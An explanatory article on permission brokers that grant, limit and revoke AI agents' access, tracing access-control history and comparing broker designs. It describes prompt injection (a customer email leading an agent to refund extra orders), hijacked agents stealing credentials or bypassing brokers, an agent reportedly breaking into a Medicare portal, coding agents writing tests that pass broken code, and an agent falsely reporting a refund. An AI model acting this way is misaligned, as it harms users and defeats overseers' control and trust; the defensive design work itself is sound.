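# Permission brokers for AI agents: how access to systems and data is granted, limited and revoked

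## Access control as practised before AI agents

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may read, change or use what in a computer system. Most of the ideas it uses date from the 1960s and 1970s, when people with different rights began to share one machine. It now has to cover a new kind of user, the AI agent, which is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to pursue a goal someone gave it. A permission broker is a component outside the agent that decides on its requests for access, and almost every part of such a broker comes from practice that predates agents. Demand for permission brokers is recent. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what AI security most needs. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance,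 behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents.

### Agents, principals and permissions

Suppose a support worker, Dana, asks an agent to refund order 4417 for 80 euros and email the customer. The AI model inside the agent can only produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, passes its tool calls to the outside world and returns the results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness first sends the model a list of messages containing Dana's request, the harness's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model might reply with a call to the tool that looks up an order. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or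 the harness reaches its step limit.

Dana and the agent are both principals, meaning people, programs or agents that a system can identify and give permissions to. A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one resource or class of resources, such as issuing refunds on orders in the web shop. A principal's authority is everything it can actually read or bring about with its permissions, which is often more than the list of permissions suggests. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with a user named O'Hara. Finding out whether O'Hara can reach file X means checking whether O'Hara is on the file's list of permitted users, whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on.

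A credential is data that proves identity or permission to a service, such as a password, key or token. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines what that principal may do. When Dana types her password, the payment system authenticates her, but it must separately decide whether she may refund 80 euros, or 8,000. A thief who logs in with Dana's password has defeated authentication. If Dana herself looks up her neighbour's orders out of curiosity, the system has identified her correctly, but she has either got past its authorization checks or there were none.

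### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force commissioned a panel to work out how users with different security clearances could share computers. The panel worried most about legitimate users who write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer, a mechanism called the reference monitor. It intercepts each reference a program makes to a file, program or device, and checks whether the user running the program is allowed to make that kind of reference.

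A reference monitor must meet three requirements. It must check every reference, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny as the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the monitor can alter its decisions. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works correctly and always runs.

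Anderson applied the requirements to a system then in use, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, much as a reference monitor would, but programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. It also failed the tampering requirement, since several teams had already broken into the system.

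Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder included the first requirement among eight design principles and called it complete mediation. It requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were therefore suspicious of the common practice of saving time by remembering that a principal passed one check and skipping the next. If someone changes the principal's permissions in between, the remembered answer is wrong until the system updates it.

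Least privilege, another of the eight, means that a principal should have only the permissions its job needs. This limits the damage an accident can do and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if something goes wrong. The principle can also apply to separate tasks done by one person. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user with access to very valuable information who signs in under a second identity, without that access, for unrelated work.

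### Lists, tickets, roles and attributes

The Air Force panel represented the rules a monitor enforces as a matrix, with a row for each principal and a column for each object. A small matrix for the support desk, with Dana and a colleague called Smith, might look like this.

| | Refund ledger | Support mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | read, write | read, send |
| Smith | read | read |

In a large organisation the full matrix would be enormous and mostly empty, so systems store it in pieces, by column or by row. An access control list is a column. The refund ledger's list has two entries, Dana for reading and writing and Smith for reading, and a guard looks up each requester in that list. A capability is a single cell, which the system gives to the principal as an unforgeable ticket. Smith holds a ticket for reading the ledger, and the guard checks the ticket but not who presents it.

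Suppose the manager of the desk wants to stop Smith from seeing the ledger. With a list, the manager deletes Smith's entry, and the guard refuses Smith the next time. With tickets, this is harder because Smith may have stored the ticket anywhere or given copies to other people. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that, in the plain form of the scheme, the only remedy is to destroy the ledger, which also cuts off everyone who still has good reason to read it. Even finding out who can read the ledger means searching the whole system for copies of the ticket. Designers can mark a ticket so that its holder cannot copy it, but then the holder also cannot pass on access when that would be useful.

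Tickets are faster to check, because the guard makes one comparison instead of searching a list. But lists identify an accountable person at every access, while tickets tend to make it less clear who that person is. Saltzer and Schroeder found that most real systems combined the two. A guard at the entrance checks a list solely to issue temporary tickets, which faster guards further inside accept. This arrangement is still very common fifty years later.

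A firm with thousands of staff can't write access lists name by name. Role-based access control instead attaches permissions to roles, such as "support worker", and assigns people to those roles. When Smith joins the support desk, one assignment grants every permission the job needs, and removing the role when Smith moves to accounting revokes them all. But roles are coarse. If a role may issue refunds, everyone who holds it may refund any order for any amount. Narrower permissions require more roles, such as one for small refunds and another for small refunds in Germany, and the firm can end up with more roles than staff.

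Attribute-based access control works out permission for each request instead of assigning it in advance. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method that evaluates attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. For example, a rule could let a support worker refund an order if the customer is in the worker's region, the amount is under 100 euros and the worker is on shift. A role can be one of the attributes, so the method is easy to combine with role-based access control. But errors in the data, such as a wrong region in the staff directory, produce wrong decisions. Auditors also can't print a fixed list of who can issue refunds, because the answer depends on the details of each request.

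### Zero trust

For a long time, companies made many access decisions once, at the edge of their network. Anyone who got past the firewall and signed in, including an intruder, could reach a broad collection of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the reaction against this, which starts with a Defense Department strategy called "black core". In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against trusting a request because of where on the network it comes from. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. Google introduced its own version, BeyondCorp, in 2014, according to *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026).

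Rose and colleagues divide the work between two components. A decision point determines whether to allow a request, and an enforcement point in the path between the requester and the resource lets the request through or blocks it. Within the decision point, a policy engine makes and logs the decision. A policy administrator then carries it out by creating any credential the session needs and instructing the enforcement point to open the connection, or to close it if the engine later reverses the decision. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists factors that can inform the decision, including the requester's role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource and whether the user's behaviour is consistent. NIST and 24 collaborators have built 19 such architectures from commercially available products.

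The location of the enforcement point matters as much as the rules it applies. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport security checkpoint. Everyone in the boarding area beyond it is trusted, and the checkpoint can do nothing more about them. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, which means moving checkpoints closer to individual resources. They also want access to last for one session, with only the privileges the task needs, and access to one resource should not give access to another. But they allow the check on the requester to have happened "sometime recently", which is much looser than complete mediation.

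### OAuth

Programs also need access to each other's data, and the early solution was to give them the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form. It gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. To revoke one program's access, the user had to change the password, which cut off all the others. A break-in at any program exposed all the data the password protected.

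OAuth replaces the password with a token. Suppose Dana's shop buys a helpdesk application with no AI in it, and Dana wants to issue refunds from it. Dana is the user (the "resource owner" in the standard), the helpdesk application is the client, and the payment service that holds the orders is the resource server. An authorization server, which the payment service trusts, issues the tokens.

1. The client sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with a request for a certain scope, meaning the operations and resources that a credential covers. Here it asks to read orders and issue refunds.
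2. Dana signs in at the authorization server, never in the helpdesk application, and agrees. Her browser returns to the client with a code that represents her agreement.
3. The client proves its own identity to the authorization server, hands over the code and receives an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and a limited lifetime.
4. The client sends the token to the payment service along with the refund request. The payment service validates the token and, if it covers the operation, carries out the refund.

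The helpdesk application never sees Dana's password, and she can revoke its access without affecting any other program. But the access she has granted is fairly broad. A scope for issuing refunds typically covers refunds on every order, not only order 4417.

OAuth is also loose about when it checks permissions. The authorization server evaluates the policies only when it creates a token, and from then on the resource server need only validate the token. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) present this as a simplification in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft that consolidates the standard with its later security fixes. It works like the guard with a list who hands out temporary tickets, and it is the remembered check that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. If the shop takes refunds away from Dana at noon, a token from 11:55 can keep working until it expires, unless something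 else notifies the payment service. Hardt and colleagues also caution that OAuth is "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". A token shows that somebody authorized the client, so sites that want to know who is signing in add another protocol, such as OpenID Connect.

### Privileged accounts

Some credentials bypass all these rules. Anyone with the administrator's password for the payment database can edit the refund ledger directly, despite the 100-euro limit. Privileged access management developed to control such accounts.

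Firms keep these secrets in a vault, a hardened server that stores passwords and keys and logs every time one is used. An engineer who has to repair a stuck refund, for example, does not know the database password and must request access from the vault. The engineer gives a reason or a repair ticket number, may have to wait for a manager's approval, and then receives either the password for an hour or a connection that the vault has opened without revealing the password. Afterwards the vault can change the password so that any copy no longer works.

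The same procedure can create the access itself. Standing access exists even when nobody is using it, whereas just-in-time access is granted when a task needs it and revoked when the task ends. An engineer with just-in-time access has no administrator's rights when no task needs them, and someone who steals the engineer's laptop at such a time gets none either. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that a person must follow before access, which leaves room for human judgement about whether the access is necessary.

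The remaining standing permissions go through periodic access reviews. Every quarter or year, managers receive a list of who holds which permissions and confirm or remove each one. Reviews catch permissions that people have kept from previous jobs. They work badly when the lists are long, because confirming everything is quick and removing a permission someone still needs brings a complaint. A mistake can also remain in place until the next review.

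### What agents change

These practices were developed for people, and for programs that people had written line by line. Valente and Zalewski, who work on security at Google's parent company Alphabet, think BeyondCorp rests on assumptions that no longer hold: that the requester is human, that actions happen at human speed, and that the application is the right boundary for trust. Standards bodies seem to agree that something is missing. The OAuth working group of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, now lists authorizing automated agents that act for users among its remaining work.

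The most obvious difference between agents and people is speed. Valente and Zalewski write that Google's older infrastructure strains under the need to authorize tens of millions of concurrent machine-driven actions per second. They don't break down the figure, and elsewhere in the paper they mention thousands of decisions per second, so their claim that demand is growing is more reliable than the number. The growth is enough to disrupt older ways of approving and reviewing access. A manager can approve an engineer's request for the database password because such requests are rare. An agent can make a day's worth of a person's requests in minutes and finish before anyone reads the log.

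Another reason roles fit agents poorly is that an agent's tasks change so often. Dana may hold the job her role describes for years, but an agent might refund order 4417 at ten o'clock and be drafting a report on late deliveries five minutes later. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that tasks that share one model can differ in identity and in what the user has granted. A role broad enough for everything the agent might do in a week is much too broad for any single task.

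An administrator also cannot predict which route an agent will take to complete a task. Zhou and Zhang observe that in conventional systems the code fixes which component calls which, so someone can work out in advance what access the helpdesk application needs, and it will need the same access tomorrow. An agent chooses its route as it works. When Dana asks it to refund order 4417, it might query the order database, search her mailbox for the receipt, or export the whole month's orders and look for the right line. Each route leads to the same refund, but the routes touch very different data, and permission for one may not cover another.

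Probably the most important assumption is that instructions stay separate from data. A conventional program keeps its instructions in code and treats a customer's message as something to store or display. Attackers have long broken this separation by entering database commands into web forms, but programmers know how to prevent that by passing the customer's text to the database separately from the command. An agent's model receives Dana's request, the harness's instructions and the customer's email as a single run of text, and it has no equally reliable way to distinguish which parts may direct it. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data in this way.

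In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, the customer's email about order 4417 might include an instruction to refund every earlier order as well, and the agent might issue those refunds.

Authentication and authorization both succeed in that case, because the request comes from the agent, the agent is working for Dana, and Dana may issue refunds. A reference monitor would also allow the request, and it would be working as designed. The 1972 panel already assumed that a program running for a user might be hostile, but it only required the monitor to confine the program to what that user may do, not to check whether the user wanted the action. An agent can start a task as the user intended and then, because of an email, act against the user's interests partway through.

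The panel's requirements are still a useful test, and current agents do poorly on it. In all four systems that Pirch and colleagues examined, the file access controls run with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who gains control of the text processing is therefore well placed to tamper with the controls, a weakness that the requirement for a tamper-proof monitor was meant to rule out.

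## What a permission broker is and how it handles a request

A permission broker is a component outside an AI agent that receives the agent's requests for access to systems and data, decides whether to grant them, supplies the means of access for those it approves, and can revoke access later. It combines two older components, a decision point and a credential vault. Unlike earlier clients of such systems, an AI agent may start following an outsider's instructions at any moment, so the broker must enforce its limits even when the agent is working for an attacker.

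A broker can be outside the agent and still run on the same laptop, provided nothing the model writes can change how the broker behaves. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) draws the agent's boundary around every component that the model's output can steer, including the software that schedules tool calls and any memory the agent reads. A line in the prompt that forbids refunds above 100 euros is inside that boundary. It probably influences the model, but the customer's email does too, and could lead the model to ignore the limit.

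The harness is harder to classify as inside or outside the agent. Yu and colleagues treat most of it as part of the agent. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design that the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, relies on the harness to check tool calls and to hold a key that the model never receives. Which view is right depends on how the harness is built. A broker built into one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined would not really be outside the agent, because it would have the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. A harness that runs its checks in a separate process is more plausibly outside.

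### What a broker leaves to other components

An identity provider is the service where people and programs sign in. If a thief enters Dana's password from an unfamiliar country, the identity provider can ask for a second proof of identity or refuse the sign-in. A broker uses the identity it receives from the provider, so once the thief has signed in as Dana, the thief's requests look like hers to the broker.

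An API is the interface through which programs call a service, and an API gateway manages the traffic from all the callers. For example, when thousands of customers check their orders on the day before Christmas, the gateway limits the rate of requests so that the order system stays up. The permission broker isn't involved because no agent is requesting access.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can access on the machine where it runs. Suppose the agent writes a script to tidy up its working files, and the script mistakenly tries to delete another task's folder. Deleting a local folder requires no credential or request to the broker, but the sandbox can block it.

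An activity monitor looks for signs of trouble in what an agent does. If the agent tells Dana it has refunded order 4417 when it never tried, the broker has no access request to refuse. A monitor that compares the agent's messages with its tool calls can catch the false report.

Real systems combine these components because a broker often needs one of them to enforce its decisions. For example, a broker that controls network traffic depends on a sandbox with only one network exit.

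### The refund, step by step

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) gives one of the more detailed descriptions of how a broker handles a request. It is an individual proposal to the IETF and contains no measurements. For Dana's refund, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. **Request.** The agent has looked up the order and is ready to refund it. It sends the broker a signed form with the service, the operation, the order, the amount, a reference to Dana's instruction, the time it needs (60 seconds) and a sentence of explanation.
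2. **Identification.** The broker checks the agent's certificate, a digital identity document that names both Dana and this particular session. By default it lasts an hour.
3. **Decision.** The decision point compares the request with its rules and with the agent's usual behaviour. It can approve, refuse or refer the request to a person, and it can approve less than the agent asked for. Here the rules allow an 80-euro refund on the order Dana named.
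4. **Credential.** A separate component receives the signed approval, fetches the shop's long-lived key to the payment service, and uses it to obtain a token that works for 60 seconds. It then erases the key from its memory.
5. **Action.** The agent sends the refund and the token to the payment service, which pays the customer.
6. **Record.** The broker logs the request, the decision, the token and its use, in storage that neither the decision point nor the credential component can alter.
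7. **Expiry.** The token stops working. Nobody can renew it, so another refund needs another request.

The decision point does not use the agent's explanation. Hartman reasons that a hijacked agent could write a very persuasive one, so the broker keeps the explanation only for investigators.

The agent needs a second request to email the customer, because a token for the payment service doesn't work at the mail service. Suppose the customer's email contains an injected instruction to refund every earlier order too. The agent may ask for those refunds, but the broker can refuse them because Dana's task covers only one order. The broker doesn't have to recognise the injection to do this, but it does need a rule that specifies the order number. If the rule only required refunds to be below 100 euros, the broker would also approve refunds for earlier orders under that amount.

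An agent might also do something other than what the broker approved, such as sending 800 euros after getting approval for 80. Silverlock prevents this by fixing the complete request, including the amount and the recipient, before the decision, and then executing exactly that request. In Hartman's sequence the agent calls the payment service itself, so the 80-euro limit holds only if the token can encode it.

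### Four designs and what a hijacked agent could steal

Yu and colleagues distinguish two ways an attacker who controls an agent can succeed. Extraction means obtaining a credential, and misuse means causing an operation that the user never authorised. The effects of extraction tend to last longer, because a stolen key also works from the attacker's own computer after the agent has stopped. They also cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them.

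| Design | What the agent holds | What a hijacked agent could steal | What it could still misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that only decides | Its usual long-lived credentials | Those credentials | Everything they open, if it can skip the check |
| Broker that issues short-lived tokens | A temporary token | The token, until it expires | Everything in the token's scope |
| Proxy that adds the credential | At most a pass for the proxy | No credential for the service itself | Any request that the proxy's rules allow |
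| Custodian that performs the operation | A label that refers to the credential | No credential | Operations the user approved by mistake or too broadly |

A service that only approves or denies each proposed call, and leaves the credentials where they were, is strictly a decision point, not a broker. It is easy to add because no key has to move, and much of the work that Zhou and Zhang survey under call checking concentrates on this task. But if the agent can read the payment key, one successful injection can send that key to an attacker, who can then make calls that bypass the check.

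Hartman prefers short-lived tokens wherever the service can issue them, as GitHub and the large cloud platforms already do. The agent calls the service directly, so the broker does not slow down every call. However, some services cannot restrict a token narrowly enough. According to Red Hat's *The last mile*, GitHub can limit a token to named repositories and a database can create a temporary user with restricted rights, but Slack offers no fine-grained scopes, so a gateway has to filter the calls. If a payment service offers only a general refund scope, someone who steals the token has up to 60 seconds to refund any payment, and a script can make many refunds in that time. For older services that issue only permanent keys, Hartman lets the broker hand over the real key as a last resort and revoke it after the task, which leaves the agent with a permanent key if the revocation fails.

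A proxy keeps even the temporary token away from the agent. Anthropic uses one for Claude Tag, a service in which people give Claude tasks in Slack channels and Claude carries them out using its own accounts. Each Slack thread runs in a separate sandbox that contains no credentials, and every outgoing request passes through Agent Proxy. If the request matches a credential rule, the proxy fetches the credential from a separate store, attaches it and sends the request on. If no rule matches but the destination is on a list of allowed sites, the proxy sends the request without a credential. It blocks all other requests.

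An administrator can limit a credential to one host, one path on that host, or read-only requests. These limits help a lot with a reporting task but less with refunds, because a refund of 80 euros and one of 8,000 may go to the same path. A hijacked agent could send either without holding the key. A proxy that also inspected the amount could stop the larger refund, but Hartman points out that it must then understand the request format of every service behind it. The proxy also adds a network hop to each call, and an outage there stops every call.

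The online retailer Zalando runs a related design and published the code in September 2026. With Zalando's *agentic-identity-broker*, Dana would choose which permissions to grant the agent at the payment service. She could set an expiry date and revoke the grant at any time. The broker encrypts and stores her token for the service. At each tool call, a gateway exchanges the agent's own token for Dana's, which never reaches the agent.

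*What I Learned Building an Identity Broker With Coding Agents* (Brennenstuhl, 2026) explains why Zalando rejected the quicker solution, a robot account with a permanent credential for each tool. When several people share an agent set up this way, it acts with their combined permissions, and nobody can tell who made which request. The first tool server went into production behind the broker in March 2026, and the first users followed in April.

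### The custodian

SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, goes furthest in separating the agent from the credential. A custodian holds the secrets and performs the operation, but only after the user has signed a description of it. For Dana's refund:

1. The agent makes its refund call with a label in place of the payment key.
2. The custodian turns the call into a standard description, *o*. It covers the operation and its details, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times it applies. The custodian adds a random number, *r*, that works only once.
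3. Dana's phone displays the description. She approves with a passkey, a signing key locked inside the device, and the phone signs the value β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)). H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, ‖ joins pieces of data together, and the label here is a fixed text that marks the purpose of the signature.
4. The same approval releases a key that unlocks the custodian's encrypted store.
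5. The custodian recomputes β from the description it received and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the amount or the order number, the fingerprints differ and the custodian refuses. If they match, it issues the refund and returns only the result to the agent.

Dana does not have to do this for every call. She can sign a standing grant that lets the agent, for example, read her inbox until the evening. But a broad standing grant reduces the protection, because a hijacked agent can misuse everything the grant covers.

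A custodian may be a proxy, and it inserts the secret in much the same way, but it accepts only what the user has signed and cannot open its own store without the user's device. Yu and colleagues compared SUDP with nine other systems and with the common practice of giving agents their tokens. None of the credential proxies, including one that Anthropic describes for its Agent SDK, tied an approval to a specific operation. Yu and colleagues wrote the comparison's definitions for the problem SUDP solves, so SUDP's good result is unsurprising, and they caution against reading the comparison as a general ranking.

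The evidence for SUDP is a set of mathematical proofs and a speed test. SUDP satisfies six of seven security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting secrets in the memory of a running custodian, needs special hardware. A call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, against 0.45 for a direct call. The test used software in place of Dana's device and left out the time she would spend reading. The demand on her attention is surely the larger burden, and Yu and colleagues leave it to future work. They also accept that the custodian will perform a harmful operation if it is displayed correctly and Dana approves it.

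### Two layers of enforcement

The Agent Access Model divides the work among several components. The component Silverlock calls the Agent Identity Broker only issues a credential, which states that a certain agent is acting for a certain person on a certain task and expires no later than the task ends. A separate access engine decides on each action. At the start of a task, it sets a ceiling on permissions that the agent can never exceed. The ceiling includes only permissions that are in an approved template for that kind of task, are held by both the person who started it and the agent service, and are allowed by the resource owner's rules. When the agent requests sensitive data, the Trust Ratchet can remove some of its remaining permissions before the agent receives the data.

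Two layers then enforce the decisions, one in the harness and one in the network. If the agent writes a small program that contacts the payment service directly, the harness may receive only a request to run a program, but the network layer controls where that program can connect. Conversely, encrypted refunds of 80 and 8,000 euros look alike on the network, but the harness can read the amount from the tool call's arguments.

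Silverlock calls for the layers to fail independently, so that a bug in the harness leaves the network rules in force. But the layers share policy and task data, so an error there would weaken both. The paper works through an example of an agent that reconciles accounts but reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often one layer catches what the other misses.

### No way around the broker

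All these designs assume that the agent has no other route to the payment service. This is the requirement that a reference monitor check every access, and it is easy to break by accident. An agent might find a key in another program's configuration file on the same machine, or an old key that an engineer left during testing.

Hartman therefore requires that the agent have no network connection to the vault, no permission to read the vault's secrets and no access to files that contain credentials. The network should also block direct connections to the services behind the broker, because a hijacked agent will not use the broker unless it has to. If the agent uses short-lived tokens, it needs to reach the service directly, so something on the path between them has to check that each call carries a token from the broker. The firm can also detect refunds that bypassed the broker by looking for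 any that appear in the payment service's log but not in the broker's.

### Putting the secrets in one place

One objection to brokers is that they put a firm's most valuable secrets in a single target. In March 2026, attackers planted a credential stealer in released versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds a firm's keys to many AI providers. Hartman estimates that the wider campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman uses the case to argue for brokers, since LiteLLM kept long-lived keys in one process. But a broker that runs as a proxy and keeps every key in one process has the same weakness.

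Secrets are at greater risk without a broker, because each agent then holds its own keys and reads emails that could trick it into revealing them. A broker can be a much simpler program that accepts only structured requests and never interprets a customer's message.

Designers can also limit what an attacker gains by breaking in. Hartman separates the decision point, which never touches credentials, from the component that delivers them. An attacker who controls the decision point gets no keys but can still approve requests for tokens, and an attacker who controls the delivery component can copy the real keys as the component uses them. Hartman rates the second threat critical and concedes that short-lived tokens cannot remove it. Under SUDP, a stolen copy of the store is useless without the user's device. But the custodian decrypts the whole store in memory to perform even one refund, so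 an attacker already inside the custodian could take every secret there.

Bugs are another danger. Zalando's team wrote its broker with coding agents, and Brennenstuhl reports that models in early 2026 regularly produced tests that passed even though the behaviour they covered was broken. The team now requires each test to fail before anyone writes the code that makes it pass. Its review agent reads its rules from the existing version of the code, so a proposed change cannot alter the rules used to review it. By late September the project had 42 feature specifications, which suggests how hard it is to keep a broker small enough to analyse completely, as Anderson's panel required.

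A firm with many agents is probably still better off keeping its secrets in one place. The case is weaker for someone with one agent and one key that grants narrow access, who has less to protect and must now defend another program.

### When the broker fails

A broker must also fail closed, which means it refuses access when part of it stops working. In Hartman's design, the agent gets no new credentials if the decision point, the vault or the log is unavailable. If only the approval service is down, the broker continues to process low-risk requests but refuses those that need a person's approval. If the identity service fails, agents with a valid certificate can carry on, but no new session can start.

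An outage at the broker stops every agent that depends on it. Dana can issue one refund by hand, but a firm that has handed thousands of refunds to agents may be tempted to keep a spare key that bypasses the broker in emergencies. Hartman lists this temptation as a separate threat and proposes an official emergency procedure. Two people must authorise it together, it ends after 30 minutes by default, the log still records everything, and a review follows.

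### Systems outside the broker's boundary

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Officials said it was carrying out a health research task at the time (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The agent used a public interface and needed no private account or password, according to OpenAI's notice as described in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

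Keeping credentials away from the agent would therefore not have prevented the breach. A broker that also controls network traffic might have prevented it by blocking every unlisted site, since the agent could then have contacted the portal only if someone had allowed it. But a person setting up a health research task could reasonably allow a public site for health statistics. The proxy would then forward the agent's requests without adding a credential, and it would have to tell an attack from an ordinary query by its content, which is much harder than matching an address.

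A broker at OpenAI can restrict OpenAI's agents, but the Australian agency that owns the portal can't restrict them with a broker of its own, which would cover only the agency's agents. An outside agent reaches the portal like any other visitor, so the agency has to protect the portal with access checks and software repairs.

The access took place on 18 June. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found it in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the event. A log of outgoing connections can at least help an operator find such a case sooner, if a person or program examines it.

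### What the log must record

If Dana's customer later disputes the refund, the payment service's log may show only that an agent made it, so the broker's log has to connect the refund to a person, a task and a decision. A useful entry, based on the fields Silverlock and Hartman list, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person who started the task | Dana |
| Program that acted | Support agent, with its session number |
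| Task | Refund order 4417 and email the customer |
| Operation | Create a refund (a change, not a read) |
| Scope requested and allowed | Order 4417, 80 euros |
| Decision | Allowed by rule, no human approver |
| Component that enforced it | Harness |
| Outcome | Completed |
| Linking number | Shared with the entries for the request and the credential |

Each entry needs separate fields for the person and the program. If the agent hands the email to a second agent, the acting program changes but the task is still Dana's. If a manager approves a larger refund, the entry should name the manager as well as Dana. Silverlock calls for investigators to be able to find out both what a given agent did and what any agent did on a given person's behalf. They can't find out the second if agents use a shared robot account.

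The outcome field needs an "unknown" value. A refund request may time out after the payment service has paid, and an agent that tries again could pay twice. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of such a request, and of the authorisation the agent used to send it, until the service confirms what happened.

The log entries must come from the components that enforce the rules, because injected text that misleads an agent can also distort its account of what it did. Hartman would keep the log beyond the broker's control and chain the entries with hashes, so that a later change to one entry can be detected from the next. The log would still have gaps, because the network layer often cannot read encrypted traffic and nothing records activity that bypasses both layers. But logging everything would fill the log with customers' personal data.

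Even a complete log entry shows only whose authority the agent used, so a refund caused by malicious instructions in an email would correctly appear under Dana's name.

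## Whose authority an agent acts under

The log would name Dana because the agent used her permissions. A firm can instead give the agent its own account, with permissions that an administrator chooses. Or it can require each action to be allowed by all of Dana, the task, the owner of the payment system and the agent service, which is the long-running program that runs agents for many people and tasks. The choice matters most when more than one person can influence what the agent does.

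### Acting as the user

The argument for lending the agent Dana's permissions is that nobody gains access they lacked before. Dana is already allowed to issue refunds, and the agent does what she asks and takes no step she couldn't have taken herself. The arrangement is also simple to run, since the payment service needs no new rules and the agent loses access to refunds when Dana does.

The weakest premise is that the agent does what Dana asks. Instructions injected into an email can change what it does, and it can misread her request even without an attacker. The premise that she could have taken every step herself is true of any single refund, but she couldn't issue a thousand in a morning. If the agent goes wrong, the only limit on the damage is Dana's own permissions, which cover far more than order 4417. For example, if she may refund any order up to 200 euros and answer everything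 in the support mailbox, the agent can too.

The argument also depends on there being exactly one user. That is true of Dana's refund, but not of a chat channel where five colleagues instruct the same agent, or of a report the agent compiles every night whether or not anyone is at work.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying fault in a short 1988 note, *The Confused Deputy*. His example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in SYSX on which language features people used, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

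The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

The user had no permission to change the billing file and never touched it directly. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied to a given file. He proposed using capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier. A ticket identifies a file, as a file name does, and also proves permission to use it. If the user had to hand over a ticket for the output file, the trick would fail because the user has no ticket for the billing file.

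An agent with its own refund account in the support desk's chat channel would be in the same position as the compiler. Suppose Smith may read the refund ledger but may not issue refunds. Smith asks the agent to refund a friend's order, and the agent calls the payment service from its own account. The payment service issues the refund because the agent's account has permission, though it would have refused the same request from Smith directly.

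If the agent acted with the authority of whoever asked, Smith's request would fail. But the agent would still use Dana's authority to follow the instruction in the customer's email to refund every earlier order, even though the customer has no right to issue refunds. Hardy's remedy helps here only if Dana's ticket is for order 4417 alone, because the agent could use a general refund ticket for any order number in the email.

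### Agent identity in Claude Tag

In Slack channels, Claude Tag posts as the Claude app, opens code changes as the Claude GitHub App, and queries the company's data through an account that an administrator set up. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (June 2026) argues for this arrangement roughly as follows.

1. Agents increasingly work after the person who asked has logged off. They schedule tasks and respond to events, so that person is no longer steering.
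2. In a shared channel several people steer at once, and no one person's permissions would be right every time.
3. The agent therefore needs permissions that belong to none of them, which an administrator sets for the workspace or the channel.

The first premise is plausible, and the trend supports it. Anthropic says the length of task that an agent can reliably finish alone doubles roughly every four months. But an agent can still be working for someone who has logged off. If Dana asks for a report at five o'clock and goes home, a grant that expires in the morning could cover the agent's work overnight. The second premise is strongest in Anthropic's own example, where three engineers and a product manager debug something together. But many requests in a channel come from one identifiable person who wants one thing.

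The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that everyone who can direct the agent in a channel is allowed to have whatever the agent can reach there. Anthropic openly accepts that a channel member who cannot open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's profile includes that repository. Anthropic calls this unusual but a necessary step for autonomous agents that serve teams.

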